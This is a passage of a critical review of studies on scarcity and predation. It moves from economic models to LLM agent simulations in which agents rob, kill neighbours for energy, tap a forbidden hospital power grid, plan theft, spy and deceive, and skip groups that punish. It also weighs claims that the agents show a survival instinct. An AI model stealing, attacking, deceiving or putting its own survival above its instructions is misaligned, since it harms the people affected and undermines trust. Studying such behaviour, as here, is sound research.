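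The evidence for the prediction about punishment was weaker. Doubling the penalty from 15 to 30 points roughly halved the odds of stealing, but the data were also compatible with no effect, and there was no clear difference between players with and without a threshold. Players below the threshold may still have had something to lose. Winning back 30 points by cooperating took six rounds, compared with three for 15 points, and each extra round below the threshold cost another 20 cents, at least until a player's earnings reached zero.

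The fourth experiment compared equal and unequal groups and found no clear difference in stealing over the whole game. Many of the poorer players had got back above the threshold after four rounds, so the groups did not stay unequal for long. During those four rounds, the odds of stealing were about twice as high in unequal groups with a threshold, but this estimate is uncertain, and trust was no lower.

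Outside the laboratory, most poor people seem to be cautious. In their 2025 study, de Courson and colleagues surveyed 472 adults in France and Britain every month for a year and asked them to choose between a sure sum and a 50 per cent chance of 800 euros. They compared the answers of people who felt least financially secure with the whole sample:

| | Refused every gamble | Accepted gambles that lose on average |
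|---|---|---|
| Whole sample | 17.4% | 6% |
| Least secure 5 per cent | 23.7% | 12% |

Both extremes were more common among the least secure, as the theory predicts if some of them are just above their threshold and others below it. When the researchers measured poverty by income and essential costs instead, they found more caution among the poorest but no significant increase in risk taking. They suggest that people know their own savings and needs better than a survey can measure them. But they accept that some people may have been panicking for other reasons, and so reported both worse finances and more willingness to gamble. The gambles were hypothetical and did not involve theft.

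Wolff, Carbuccia and colleagues (2026), in *Living on the Edge*, also found that people close to the threshold were mostly cautious. Cheating and stealing appeared only in rare cases of severe hardship with no outside support. Du Buisson de Courson admits that he entirely overlooked help from friends and relatives when building his models, and he worries about researchers taking a "toy model" too seriously.

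Help from others can change the agent's choice in the nightfall example. If a neighbour gives the agent with 8 units one more, the agent can work, end the day with exactly 10 units and survive without stealing.

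## Language-model agents that rob, and the authorities they set up

De Courson and Nettle's agents stole when poor because of the payoffs, without being instructed to. In *Artificial Leviathan*, a simulation by Dai and colleagues, the prompt includes the instruction "If food is less than 1, your next action will be to rob food." This instruction can explain only some of the robberies, because a day's farming usually brings the agents several days' food. The robbing ended with every agent submitting to a single ruler, the result for which the simulation is best known.

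### What the agents want and how they rob

All nine agents ran on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, which Dai and colleagues chose because GPT-4 was too slow for long runs. Much stronger models have since replaced GPT-3.5 Turbo and might behave quite differently in the same world.

The prompt describes each agent's own aggressiveness, covetousness (how far it wants more than it needs) and strength, along with drives that all the agents share. It says they enjoy food and want glory, meaning high social position, which depends on their land, food and the fights they have won. They are self-centred, suspicious of strangers and free of ethical restraint. They want to live in peace, but glory matters more to them than survival.

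An agent takes one action a day. According to its prompt, a successful robbery raises its social position, but farming does not. Agents can also trade or donate, but none donated in any run.

If the target of a robbery resists, the robber wins with probability

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{\,s_{\text{target}} - s_{\text{robber}}}}$$

where $s$ is strength. This is Hirshleifer's contest formula with $k = 1$ and a fixed trait in place of effort. Most strengths lie between 0.5 and 0.9, and even an agent at the top of that range beats one at the bottom only 60 per cent of the time. Fights are therefore close to coin tosses. In a sample log, a robber that lost a fight dropped one unit of social position and kept its food.

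By Becker's rule, robbing a neighbour of food is a poor choice on the first day. The neighbour has 2 units, so a 50% chance of taking them all is worth 1 unit on average, compared with an average harvest of 5. Robbing the neighbour of land makes more sense, because each extra unit of land adds half a unit of food to every later harvest, and any victory brings glory.

An earlier version of the paper by Dai and colleagues casts doubt on these figures because it gives each agent 10 units of land in one passage but 1 unit in another. One unit would yield only half the food an agent eats. The sample log supports the higher figure, since an agent in it offers 2 units of land on the first day and later harvests 2.8 units of food.

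An agent that concedes permanently becomes the robber's subordinate and gives up control of its food and land in return for protection. The subordinate may not resist or act against its superior, and can deal only with members of the same group. If the superior later concedes to another agent, all its subordinates also come under that agent.

### A ruler by day 21

In the run that Dai and colleagues describe in most detail, robbery at first made up more than 60 per cent of all actions. As agents began to concede, robbery declined and farming increased. By day 21, all the other agents had submitted to one agent, directly or through a chain of superiors. All four runs with the standard settings ended with a single ruler. Dai and colleagues report that, across 85 runs, robbery fell from 39 to 4 per cent of actions.

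They compare this with Thomas Hobbes's argument in *Leviathan* (1651) that people without a government live in a war of all against all, and escape it by giving power to a sovereign. They call the period before the first submission a state of nature, and the society under a single ruler a commonwealth.

They also changed the settings to see which ones mattered:

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Shorter memory, down to a single day | more than 90 days on average to reach a single ruler, and sometimes none |
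| Memory erased whenever an agent's role changes | a larger rise in accepted trades after submission |
| Model limited to its likeliest answers | only robbery and resistance |
| Much more random answers | invented actions such as "party" and "inherit" |
| 5 or 15 agents instead of 9 | no strong effect |
| Different aggressiveness or covetousness | weak effects |

The effect of memory probably comes from the prompt, which instructs an agent to concede to a robber only after losing to that robber many times. An agent that remembers only one day can't recall many defeats. Dai and colleagues agree that the result is consistent with their instructions.

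The third row of the table concerns a setting called Top P. At 0.5, the model chooses only among the most likely next words that together make up half of the total probability. Robbery was already the most common action early in an ordinary run, so this limit would leave the agents doing little else. In the earlier version of the paper, Dai and colleagues treated the most likely answer as the most intelligent one and suggested that rational agents see little point in farming. The first-day figures for food don't support that, although an agent that cares mainly about glory might still prefer to rob. The later version describes Top P mainly as a measure of how predictable the agents are.

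Dai and colleagues suggest that the traits had weak effects because language models respond little to individual words. The numbers may also have been hard for the model to interpret. The prompt gives the range of covetousness as 1.1 to 1.6, but the distribution in the paper would put about 96 per cent of agents outside that range unless the program cuts off extreme values.

### Was the sovereign written in?

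A single ruler follows almost directly from the submission rule. The simulation starts with nine independent agents. Each time one concedes to another, the number of independent agents falls by one, and no subordinate can become independent again. After eight such concessions, one ruler is left. As long as independent agents keep robbing each other and sometimes concede, the simulation will eventually reach that point and can't settle into three rival groups or a council of equals.

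The agents still have to concede, and some don't. Those limited to their most likely answers kept resisting, which delayed or prevented a common ruler. The model therefore mainly affects how soon agents give in, and the prompt affects that too.

The fall in robbery is harder to attribute to the agents' own judgement, because their instructions change when they submit. Before, an agent's prompt includes an instruction not to trust others in a trade. Afterwards, it includes statements that the agent knows everyone in its group well and that the superior will punish anyone who cheats, along with a ban on robbing the superior or anyone outside the group. These changes would probably reduce robbery and increase trade somewhat even if the agents had learned nothing from being robbed. The ruler also "effectively" controls all its subordinates' property, so this peace resembles the domination without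 robbery that Skaperdas described.

The agents seem to respond to how their robberies turn out. They waited longer before robbing again if the last target had resisted than if it had conceded. But a target that concedes can never resist that robber again, so the robber may return sooner because it now has a safe target, rather than because success has made it bolder in general.

GPT-3.5 may also have reproduced a story from its training text, which almost certainly included discussions of Hobbes. The prompt uses much of his vocabulary, including "glory", "commonwealth" and "pleasures of the mind". A model that linked these words to Hobbes could produce early conflict and later submission without weighing the costs of either. However, each agent chooses only its own next action and isn't asked to tell the story of a society. The runs can't show which explanation is right, because the agents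 would probably behave in much the same way under either.

Dai and colleagues partly answer these objections. They accept that they have not recreated Hobbes's account of human psychology, and claim only a "structurally Hobbesian dynamic". They report that the broad pattern held across most settings they varied. But varying the number of agents or their aggressiveness doesn't test the submission rule. A better test would be to let subordinates leave their superiors, or to describe the same world without Hobbes's vocabulary.

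*MASS* (2026) reports a similar decline in another simulation with language-model agents. The agents put about 23 per cent of their society's resources into conflict under anarchy, and less than 10 per cent once governance had emerged. The paper presents this as support for the theory that states arise from conflict, but most theories of the state would predict less fighting under a government, whether or not fighting created it.

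### Asking a model who would steal

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Law in Silico*, studied theft as a single decision. For each simulated person, their program draws an age, sex, education, income, religion and any drug use or contact with gangs from the statistics of one of four unnamed countries. A language model reads this profile and a short scene. In the theft scene, the person longs for luxury and sees a Hermès bag they can't afford. The model answers with one letter to say whether the person borrows money, steals the bag or walks away. In the assault scene, a stranger in a bar spills beer on the person and shoves them, and one option is to hit the stranger with a bottle.

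Wang and colleagues ran each scene with 10,000 people per country and compared the results with official crime rates. These are the figures per 1,000 people:

| | Official rate | Llama 3.3 | Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft, Country A | 13.5 | 10.3 | 11.6 |
| Theft, Country B | 15.7 | 15.9 | 17.9 |
| Theft, Country C | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| Theft, Country D | 0.4 | 24.1 | 2.8 |
| Assault, Country A | 2.6 | 119.9 | 2.5 |
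| Assault, Country B | 1.7 | 71.3 | 2.2 |
| Assault, Country C | 0.1 | 362.4 | 0.1 |
| Assault, Country D | 0.3 | 410.0 | 21.7 |

Qwen's simulated crime rates roughly match the real ones in the first three countries, but in Llama's simulation of Country D, 41 per cent of people attack a stranger with a bottle. Wang and colleagues still conclude that the simulated rates largely match the real ones. They suggest that police in developing countries such as C and D record too few crimes, but under-recording can't explain a gap that large.

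Even the close matches are hard to interpret, because an official rate counts recorded crimes per person, while the simulated rate is the share of people who would steal in one situation. If everyone passed such a shop window ten times a year and made a new choice each time, Qwen's 11.6 thefts per 1,000 people would become 116. The models' training data may also have included the countries' crime statistics.

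Qwen's simulated thieves tend to be poor. In Country A, 18 per cent of unemployed people steal the designer bag, compared with 0.4 per cent of those with jobs. Only about 4 per cent of people are unemployed, but they commit roughly two thirds of the thefts. These thieves are short of money, but they don't need the bag to survive, and the model is predicting what a poor person would do without facing any scarcity itself. In Country A, it also predicts theft only when a person's profile mentions drug use, which looks more like a stereotype than a realistic account of shoplifting.

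Wang and colleagues then told the model what punishment a thief could expect, at six levels from none to more than seven years in prison. In Country A, theft rose sharply when the model read that there would be no consequences. It fell to zero at the fourth level, one to two years in prison and a large fine. Even the poorest people stopped stealing at that level, whereas in de Courson and Nettle's model harsher penalties barely deter an agent below the threshold. The descriptions mix the severity of punishment with the chance of being caught (at the lowest level, people "rarely get in trouble for it"), so the experiment can't show which of the two deters theft, a distinction that matters in Becker's model.

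*CrimeMind* (2025) simulates crime across a city and builds routine activity theory into its agents' reasoning. This criminological theory holds that crime occurs where a motivated offender meets a suitable target that nobody is guarding. Tests that removed parts of the system showed that reasoning from the theory was critical. As in *Artificial Leviathan*, some of the agents' behaviour comes from a theory the modellers supplied.

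### A company, three workers and a changing law

In a second experiment, Wang and colleagues let the law change. A company and three workers, all run by DeepSeek-Chat, live in an isolated town for four simulated months. The company tries to maximise its profit, for instance by cutting wages or imposing overtime. The workers can negotiate, sue, strike or damage its property. In separate calls, the model also judges lawsuits, sets penalties and writes new laws when existing ones don't cover a case. Little of this is predation as defined above, although keeping wages that workers have already earned comes close.

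Without any law, the workers' protests won small concessions at first. The company then offered some workers bonuses to break up the protests. It made such offers eight times over six runs, and in seven cases at most one worker kept protesting. With a legislature, the company ignored lawsuits until there were laws to support them. As each law closed a loophole, the company looked for another way to exploit the workers. Average worker welfare, a score based on cash, hours, wages and safety spending, was 67.5 with the legislature and 58.8 without any law.

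A corrupt legal system helped the company. When 70 per cent of rulings and laws that favoured the workers were reversed in the company's favour, the workers filed 3.7 lawsuits per run instead of 7, and the company filed 4.3 instead of 0.8. When workers had to pay 200 dollars and be absent for a day to sue, their average welfare was 69.6 instead of 74.7. Each version was run only six times, so the differences in welfare could be due to chance if the spread Wang and colleagues report is the variation between runs.

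### When the agents have to enforce the rules

In these legal experiments, the program carries out the punishments. Zhang and Shang point out that agents may elect an officeholder with no real authority, and argue that economic relations depend on the rights the environment enforces. Punishment works less well when language-model agents have to carry it out themselves.

Researchers usually test this with a *public goods game*. Each player gets some tokens and decides how many to put into a common pot, which the program enlarges and divides equally among the players. The group does best if everyone contributes, but each player does better by keeping its own tokens, which is free-riding rather than theft. In many experiments, people pay to punish free riders, and contributions rise.

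In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), agents that contributed more were punished more. In the models where this pattern was strongest, it appeared in the first round, so it wasn't revenge, and the name given to the punishment didn't explain it either. Allowing punishment didn't increase cooperation at any group size tested. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) found that allowing punishment lowered contributions in four of nine models. Vinitsky and colleagues' trained agents did better, but they earned a reward for punishing the same behaviour as the rest of the group.

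Some agents avoid punishment if they can. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) had agents play a public goods game and choose in each round between a group whose members could punish each other and one where nobody could. According to the summary in *PAVE* (2026), agents running on reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, chose the group without punishment and exploited it, while agents running on GPT-4o joined the group with punishment and cooperated. More capable models may therefore be harder to govern through voluntary institutions, though the game doesn't show whether they would also steal more.

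Outside enforcement seems more effective. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) describes work by Syrnikov and colleagues in which only strict enforcement stopped agents from colluding in a market. It also notes that such studies often involve just two agents and fixed rules of interaction. Leaders can also help. *PAVE* describes a study in which groups of GPT-4 agents managing shared resources survived longer with an elected leader than without one.

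*HarvestBench* (2026) is one of the few of these studies that let agents steal. In it, nine newer models drive tractors that harvest corn and can kill animals on the way. All nine took corn from a neighbour's field, whether or not the instructions stressed morality, and only two, Sonnet 5 and Sol, took less than half of it. However, the neighbour's field was closer, so stealing also saved time and put fewer animals at risk. The moral instructions affected what models did when they met an animal, where the choice was spelled out for them, but had no effect on which field they harvested, where the instructions left the choice implicit. Castelfranchi and colleagues could program a norm of possession into their agents, but such a norm may therefore have little effect on language-model agents unless something reminds them of it when they are about to take the goods.

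In *Constitutional Arms Races in the Public Goods Game* (2026), two factions of three agents, each with its own constitution, gather materials for building projects. They can also steal, with a 40 per cent chance of success, or attack, with a 25 per cent chance. The designers turned off hunger to make the factions' scores easier to interpret, so the experiment doesn't test whether a constitution restrains starving agents.

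*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) includes starvation but not theft. Five agents share a fishery and write their own rules, much as Akkil and colleagues' agents can amend their constitution. The program enforces whatever rules the five adopt. When fish were plentiful, self-government made it 22.5 percentage points more likely that all five survived. In the harshest version, the catch could not feed all five, so they could all survive only by living off earlier savings. Self-government no longer gave them an advantage in that version.

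## Starving language-model agents: the controlled tests of scarcity

Masumori and Ikegami built a world in which agents can both starve and steal, unlike the fishery, where the five agents could starve but not steal. Their world is a 30 by 30 grid modelled on Sugarscape, and an agent gains 50 units of energy when it steps onto an energy source. Each agent sees the 5 by 5 block of squares around it and can send messages slightly further. Besides moving, it can give energy to a neighbour, use 150 units to have a child, or kill a neighbour and take its energy.

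In the largest runs, up to 60 agents lived together for 1,000 steps. GPT-4o agents shared often and attacked occasionally. Gemini 2.5 Flash agents shared less when they attacked more, and GPT-4.1-mini agents mostly tried to have children. Hunger does not obviously explain the attacks, at least with GPT-4o, because Masumori and Ikegami describe those agents as exploring the grid even though they had enough energy.

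### Two agents and no food

In the two-agent test, each agent had 20 units and there was no food, but the agents were still told that the grid had energy sources. Many pairs therefore searched together until both agents died. Others fought, and one agent announced, "Apologies, but I need energy to survive. Initiating attack."

Masumori and Ikegami ran the test with eight models. They also repeated it with one sentence added to the prompt: "You are a player in a simulation game." These are the shares of trials with an attack or a gift of energy:

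| Model | Attack, standard prompt | Attack, game prompt | Gift, standard prompt | Gift, game prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83.3% | 16.7% | 0% | 16.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0% | 0% | 0% | 16.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 0% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 0% | 83.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
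| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The paper does not give the number of trials, but every percentage is a multiple of one sixth, which suggests six trials per model and prompt. The averages are also consistent with six trials. For example, Claude Sonnet 4 made 0.333 gifts per trial with a standard deviation of 0.816, which is what one trial with two gifts and five with none would produce. GPT-4o's "83.3%" therefore most likely means five trials out of six.

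Six trials give only a rough idea of how often a model attacks. A model that attacks in a third of all trials would still make no attacks in six trials about 9 per cent of the time. The absence of attacks is stronger evidence for the five models that never attacked under either prompt, since each was tested twelve times.

Masumori and Ikegami's results don't support their claim that aggression emerged only in larger models, or their warning that the problem may grow as models improve. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 never attacked, though each is the larger model in its pair. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the smaller of the two Gemini models, attacked as often as Gemini 2.5 Pro under the standard prompt. The developer seems to matter more than size, since both Gemini models attacked and neither Claude model did, but eight models are too few to be sure.

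The test also gave the agents no option to work. GPT-4o attacked in five of six trials, but there was no comparison in which the same two agents had an energy source nearby, so the results cannot show that hunger made killing more likely.

### What the game sentence changed

With the extra sentence in the prompt, GPT-4o attacked in one of six trials, compared with five of six without it. This drop is large but could be due to chance, because even if the sentence had no effect, six attacks in twelve trials would split at least this unevenly about 8 per cent of the time.

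Gemini 2.5 Flash went from three attacks to none, while Gemini 2.5 Pro attacked three times under each prompt. The published table shows that both Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o became more peaceful, but the paper's text describes Flash as moving in the opposite direction from GPT-4o, with no aggression under the standard prompt. Across the eight models, the number of trials with gifts rose from 6 out of 48 to 11.

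Masumori and Ikegami take the fall in GPT-4o's attacks when it was told it was in a game as a sign that its aggression came from a genuine survival instinct rather than strategic play. They reason that an agent that attacks as a game strategy should attack at least as readily once it is told it is in a game.

An equally good argument supports the opposite conclusion. The sentence about games did not change the energy, the neighbour or the threat of death, yet it stopped most of the attacks, which would be odd if an instinct to survive had caused them. The standard prompt never claims that the danger is real, and it already describes a grid, energy units and a list of permitted moves. This weakens the possible reply that an agent which takes itself to be a player no longer believes it will really die.

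GPT-4o may instead have written what usually comes next in each kind of text. In survival stories, starving people often turn on each other. A text about players in a simulation may suggest teamwork or sportsmanship. This is also a guess, but it would explain why wording alone can make a difference.

### Objections to the survival instinct

A survival instinct should show up in more than one situation. In a second test, Masumori and Ikegami used a prompt to order a single agent to fetch treasure from the north within 20 steps. The route was safe in one version and led through poison in the other, where the prompt included a warning that stepping on the poison would soon kill the agent.

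On the safe route, seven of the eight models always obeyed, and GPT-4o-mini obeyed half the time. With poison in the way, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro still always obeyed, Gemini 2.5 Flash obeyed in 83.3 per cent of trials, and GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku obeyed a third of the time.

Across the eight models, those that attacked were no more careful with their own lives than those that did not, which is not what one would expect if a single drive lay behind both tests. Gemini 2.5 Pro killed its neighbour in half of the trials without food but walked into the poison every time. Claude 3.5 Haiku usually gave energy away while starving, though it usually refused to enter the poison.

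Refusing the order is also weak evidence of self-preservation. An agent that expects to die on the way may refuse because it could not then bring back the treasure. A better test would use an order that the agent could complete only by dying.

A more general problem is that Masumori and Ikegami count almost any behaviour as survival-oriented. Some agents attacked to save themselves, some gave energy away, and some spent 150 units on a child. They call these self-preservation, group welfare and reproductive success, and conclude that all the models made survival-oriented decisions. But if killing a neighbour and feeding it are both signs of a survival instinct, it is hard to see what behaviour would show that an agent lacked one. They do leave open whether the agents form goals of their own or only reproduce patterns in text.

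### Stealing power from a hospital

*Survival at Any Cost?* (Mohammadi and Yavari, 2025) varies the amount of resources while keeping the model the same. In its simulation, DECIDE-SIM, four agents running on the same model try to stay alive for 13 turns. Each uses one unit of power per turn and needs 12.5 units to last to the end. An agent can draw up to 5 units per turn from a shared battery. It can also tap the city's power grid, which always yields 10 units and never runs out.

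According to the prompt, the grid supplies hospitals and homes, using it harms humans, and doing so is forbidden and "a major ethical violation". Each use of the grid counts as one transgression. Within the story this is theft, because the power belongs to people who have not agreed to give it up, but those people exist only in the prompt and no simulated agent loses anything. The four agents cannot rob or otherwise prey on each other.

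At the high resource level, each agent starts with 30 units and the battery holds another 30. At the medium level both figures are 15, and at the low level both are 10. Agents need more than they start with only at the low level, where each is 2.5 units short and the battery holds exactly enough to cover all four shortfalls. If the agents share the battery equally, none of them ever has to use the grid to survive.

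Mohammadi and Yavari ran each of eleven models ten times at each level. The table gives the average number of transgressions per run for all four agents combined. The agents have 52 turns between them.

| Model | High (30 units) | Medium (15 units) | Low (10 units) | Agents alive at the end, low level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 24.7 | 34.3 | 36.0 | 100% |
| o4-mini | 26.6 | 30.8 | 34.2 | 100% |
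| Qwen 2.5 72B | 19.7 | 27.6 | 31.3 | 100% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 70B | 18.0 | 23.2 | 21.0 | 97.5% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 12.2 | 9.6 | 13.8 | 92.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 7.9 | 5.9 | 8.4 | 92.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 5.1 | 5.0 | 5.4 | 67.5% |
| Mistral Nemo | 4.8 | 5.5 | 4.5 | 75% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 3.9 | 3.5 | 2.6 | 50% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 45% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash 8B | 0.0 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 40% |

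Most models used the grid even when they had more than twice the power they needed. The payoffs help explain this, because tapping the grid never fails and nobody punishes it, so by Becker's rule it is worth doing at any level of wealth. An agent with plenty of power also has little else to do with its turns. The moral warning is the only deterrent, and its effect varied enormously between models.

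The prompt also gives each agent the primary goal of surviving by maintaining its personal power. Masumori and Ikegami gave their agents no such goal. A model that takes this goal literally might keep collecting power long after its survival is secure.

At the other extreme, more than half of the agents running on Claude 3.5 Haiku died at the low level, and they almost never used the grid. This may have been restraint, but they also planned badly, since all four would have lived if each had taken 2.5 units from the battery.

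Averaged over the eleven models, transgressions rose from 11.2 per run at the high resource level to 13.4 at the medium level and 14.4 at the low level. Gemini 2.0 Flash, o4-mini and Qwen 2.5 72B account for most of the rise. Mohammadi and Yavari found a statistically significant response to resources in five of the eleven models, but one of the five, Gemini 1.5 Flash 8B, went only from no transgressions to fewer than one per run.

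About two thirds of the average rise came between the high and medium levels, where every agent had enough to survive. The step from medium to low, which puts lives at risk, added only about one transgression per run. Seven models used the grid more after that step and four used it less. If real need were driving the agents, as it does in de Courson and Nettle's model, the second step should have increased transgressions more than the first.

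The agents may have misjudged what they needed. In one log, an agent running on Gemini 2.0 Flash has 16 units on turn 5 and calls this "dangerously low", although it needs power for at most nine more turns. The program may encourage such mistakes. When an agent's power falls below 5 units, the program adds a warning to its prompt that it is in a personal crisis. An agent that only waited would see this warning near the end at the medium level, even though it had enough power to finish, but would never see it at the high level.

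### Adding guilt to the prompt

Mohammadi and Yavari also tried to make agents behave better. They gave each agent running on Gemini 2.0 Flash or Qwen 2.5 72B, two of the worst-behaved models, a guilt score that rose by 10 when the agent tapped the grid and then fell by 1 per turn. While the score was high, the prompt included a statement that the agent felt a strong sense of guilt and an impulse to put things right. A separate satisfaction score rose when agents shared power or met.

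For comparison, some agents had no such numbers. Their prompt said from the start that tapping the grid would make them feel guilty and that sharing would make them feel connected to the group. These are the transgressions per run:

| Model | Treatment | High | Medium | Low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | none | 24.7 | 34.3 | 36.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | fixed moral instructions | 2.7 | 7.3 | 8.5 |
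| Gemini 2.0 Flash | guilt after each offence | 4.8 | 6.5 | 8.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | none | 19.7 | 27.6 | 31.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | fixed moral instructions | 1.8 | 5.7 | 20.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | guilt after each offence | 3.6 | 5.7 | 6.9 |

The guilt messages cut transgressions by 75 to 80 percent. When Mohammadi and Yavari removed the guilt messages but kept the satisfaction messages, Gemini 2.0 Flash's transgressions rose back to 33.1 at the low level. Letting agents also keep a written memory of their guilt reduced the two models' transgressions to 5.7 and 3.9 at that level.

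The paper describes fixed instructions as far less effective than the guilt messages, but this is clearly true only of Qwen 2.5 72B at the low power level. With plenty of power, the fixed instructions worked slightly better for both models. The weakness of the fixed instructions is that some agents planned around them, deciding to tap the grid now and share some power later to relieve the guilt they had read about. Mohammadi and Yavari call this transactional morality.

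Transgressions rose with scarcity under every treatment in the table, even where they were rare. The moral instructions almost stopped Qwen 2.5 72B from using the grid when power was plentiful, but under the same instructions the model used it more than eleven times as often at the low power level. A test of a model's restraint run only when resources are plentiful could therefore be badly misleading.

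### A robot among hungry humans

In *Survival Games* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), agents can steal from each other. Two simulated humans and a robot servant owned by one of them are trapped in a town with no food coming in. A language model makes the robot's decisions, and GPT-4o plays both humans. A character needs three units of food a day to stay healthy. It starts with three points of health and loses one for each missing unit, so a single day without food kills it.

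The robot's prompt describes it as loyal and tells it to help its owner. It also states that avoiding death is always the top priority, that others are unlikely to give food away, and that, morality aside, one can take food "by robbing or stealing". Any theft would therefore follow a prompt that suggested stealing without ordering it.

Chen and colleagues first gave each character 15 units, enough for five days of full meals, and ran each of five models three times. A language model then searched the logs for misconduct and found no theft or violence by any robot. The robot running on DeepSeek-R1 averaged 4.33 offences per run, of which 3.67 were spying and 0.67 deception. Spying included watching someone for a chance to get extra food. The robots running on GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo committed no offences.

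These runs barely test scarcity, because the characters did not run out of food. The robot running on GPT-4o died after two days on average and left 12 of its 15 units uneaten. In every set of runs, the robot, its owner and the other human each left at least 4 units uneaten on average. They starved because they failed to eat, so stealing more food would not have helped them.

In a second test, the robot faced a real shortage. It started with nothing, while its owner had 10 units and the other human had 100. Chen and colleagues ran the test ten times per model and recorded only the robot's plan for the first day. DeepSeek-R1's ten plans contained 36 offences, including 17 thefts, 7 cases of spying, 4 of intended harm and 3 of deception. o4-mini's plans contained two thefts. DeepSeek-V3's plans contained no offences, although its robot was just as close to death.

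DeepSeek-R1 never stole when it had food and often planned to steal when it had none. This is the clearest sign in these studies that the same model turns to theft when it is starving. But this compares thefts in one test with plans to steal in the other, and the tests also differ in other ways. In the second, someone nearby had a hundred units, so there was far more to steal. The town as a whole had plenty of food, so the model faced death because it had no food of its own, not because food was scarce overall.

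Ethical instructions in the prompt eliminated every offence from all three models' plans. Fixed moral instructions also worked well in DECIDE-SIM when power was plentiful, but they failed with Qwen 2.5 72B when it was scarce. The robot's plans covered a single day, so the test would have missed an agent that began offending only after several days of hunger.

### Hunger where nobody can steal

In some simulated economies, agents can starve but have no way to take what others own. In *The Energy Society* (Hansen, Tonini and colleagues, 2026), five agents lose energy for every word they generate, and larger models lose more per word. Agents earn energy by answering exam questions, which the simulation calls jobs. An agent that runs out of energy stops acting unless another agent donates some.

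Hansen and colleagues cut the number of jobs per day from 12 to 6. When each agent's goal was to maximise its own energy, the three smaller models still stayed active for all 30 days and earned more than they spent. The two larger models always ran out of energy, as they had with 12 jobs. Agents with this goal made no donations with either number of jobs. When the goal was to maximise the energy of the whole group, some agents donated so much that they ran out themselves.

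Predation was impossible in these runs, but in a separate version, an agent could spend 10 units to sabotage a job so that nobody earned anything from it. Only the agent running on Qwen3-8B did so, four times across five runs, and only when agents were pursuing their own energy. Sabotage brings the saboteur no energy, so it isn't predation, though it could hold back a rival. This version kept the usual 12 jobs, so it doesn't show whether scarcity would have made sabotage more common.

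The competing agents also gave each other self-serving advice, more often recommending the same job to several rivals while choosing a different one for themselves. Agents who succeeded at the same job split its pay, so rivals who followed this advice would earn less. This was a mild way to gain at others' expense, and the agents had almost no other way to do so.

Zhang and Shang also ruled out theft, and in their worlds hungry agents often got help. In 12 of these worlds, agents who could not meet the next day's charge received 34 transfers, 32 of which covered it. When Zhang and Shang removed the instruction to survive in four further worlds, but still let agents run out of energy, gifts that kept others going remained about as common.

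In a world with no paid work, the agents talked and held elections but transferred nothing to each other. This is weak evidence about scarcity, because it was a single world and all six agents dropped out when they reached a limit on calls to their model, while they still had energy. Neither study can show what a starving agent would do if it could steal. They do show that simulated hunger can be followed by gifts, idleness or no particular response, which is easy to overlook when agents can only attack or die.

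### Conquest and killing for sugar

Two studies with GPT-4o-mini let agents take nearly everything a victim owns. *An LLM-enhanced Agent-Based Model of a Sustainability Game*, by Bertolotti, Roman and colleagues, uses a game in which each agent is a country with clean industry, dirty industry and weapons. An attack uses up weapons on both sides, and if the attacker has any left, it seizes all the victim's industry. Dirty industry and weapons wear down a shared natural environment, and everyone loses if it runs out.

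Agents could prey on each other, and in some runs they fought until only one remained. But most of the instructions in these experiments tell agents how to play. Under the "killer" strategy, an agent should attack when it has far more weapons than its targets, and under "avenger" it should always attack anyone with more dirty industry. Without such guidance, and with few neighbours to fight, agents could reach a balance with each other and with the environment.

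Bertolotti and colleagues started every run with 2,000 units of environment and varied the number of agents from 5 to 30, so each agent's share ranged from 400 units down to 67. But adding agents also added industry and weapons, so scarcity was not the only thing that changed. Attackers cannot seize any of the environment, so predation does not directly relieve the shortage. One strategy also instructs agents to attack everyone if they expect the environment to run out, so any link between scarcity and violence among agents with that strategy comes from the prompt.

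Moroni, Prefumo and colleagues stayed closer to Sugarscape in *Emergent Kin-Based Behavior in LLM Artificial Societies*. Fifty agents look for sugar on a grid, have children and may attack anyone next to them. The agent with more sugar nearly always wins, because luck adds less than one unit to either side. The winner takes all the loser's sugar, and the loser dies. Agents know how much sugar they have but not how much their neighbours have.

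Each agent also has a number between −1 and 1, which its children inherit with small changes. According to the prompt, agents are more inclined to attack each other the further apart their numbers are. Predation occurred, but the difference in numbers explained less than 0.1 per cent of the variation in decisions to attack. A stated disposition towards violence may therefore affect behaviour far less than an order to attack, at least with this model.

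Agents attacked more often when they had more sugar than their target, although they could not see the target's sugar. Moroni and colleagues call this emergent combat rationality. A simple explanation is that agents attack more when they have a lot of sugar, since such agents usually have more than their neighbors. If so, well-fed agents attack more than hungry ones, which is the opposite of what we would expect if desperation drove theft. That would also be sensible, because a starving agent that attacks in this simulation will usually die, whereas in the test by Masumori and Ikegami the attacker always won.

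Moroni and colleagues varied the food from 0.5 to 3 units of sugar per square on average. On the smallest grid, the population shrank almost three times as fast with the least food as with the most. This alone does not show that agents killed each other more often, because hunger would also make the population shrink faster. The main findings from the experiment concern whom agents attack and when they hold an advantage, not whether scarcity makes them more violent.

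### Does less food lead to more predation?

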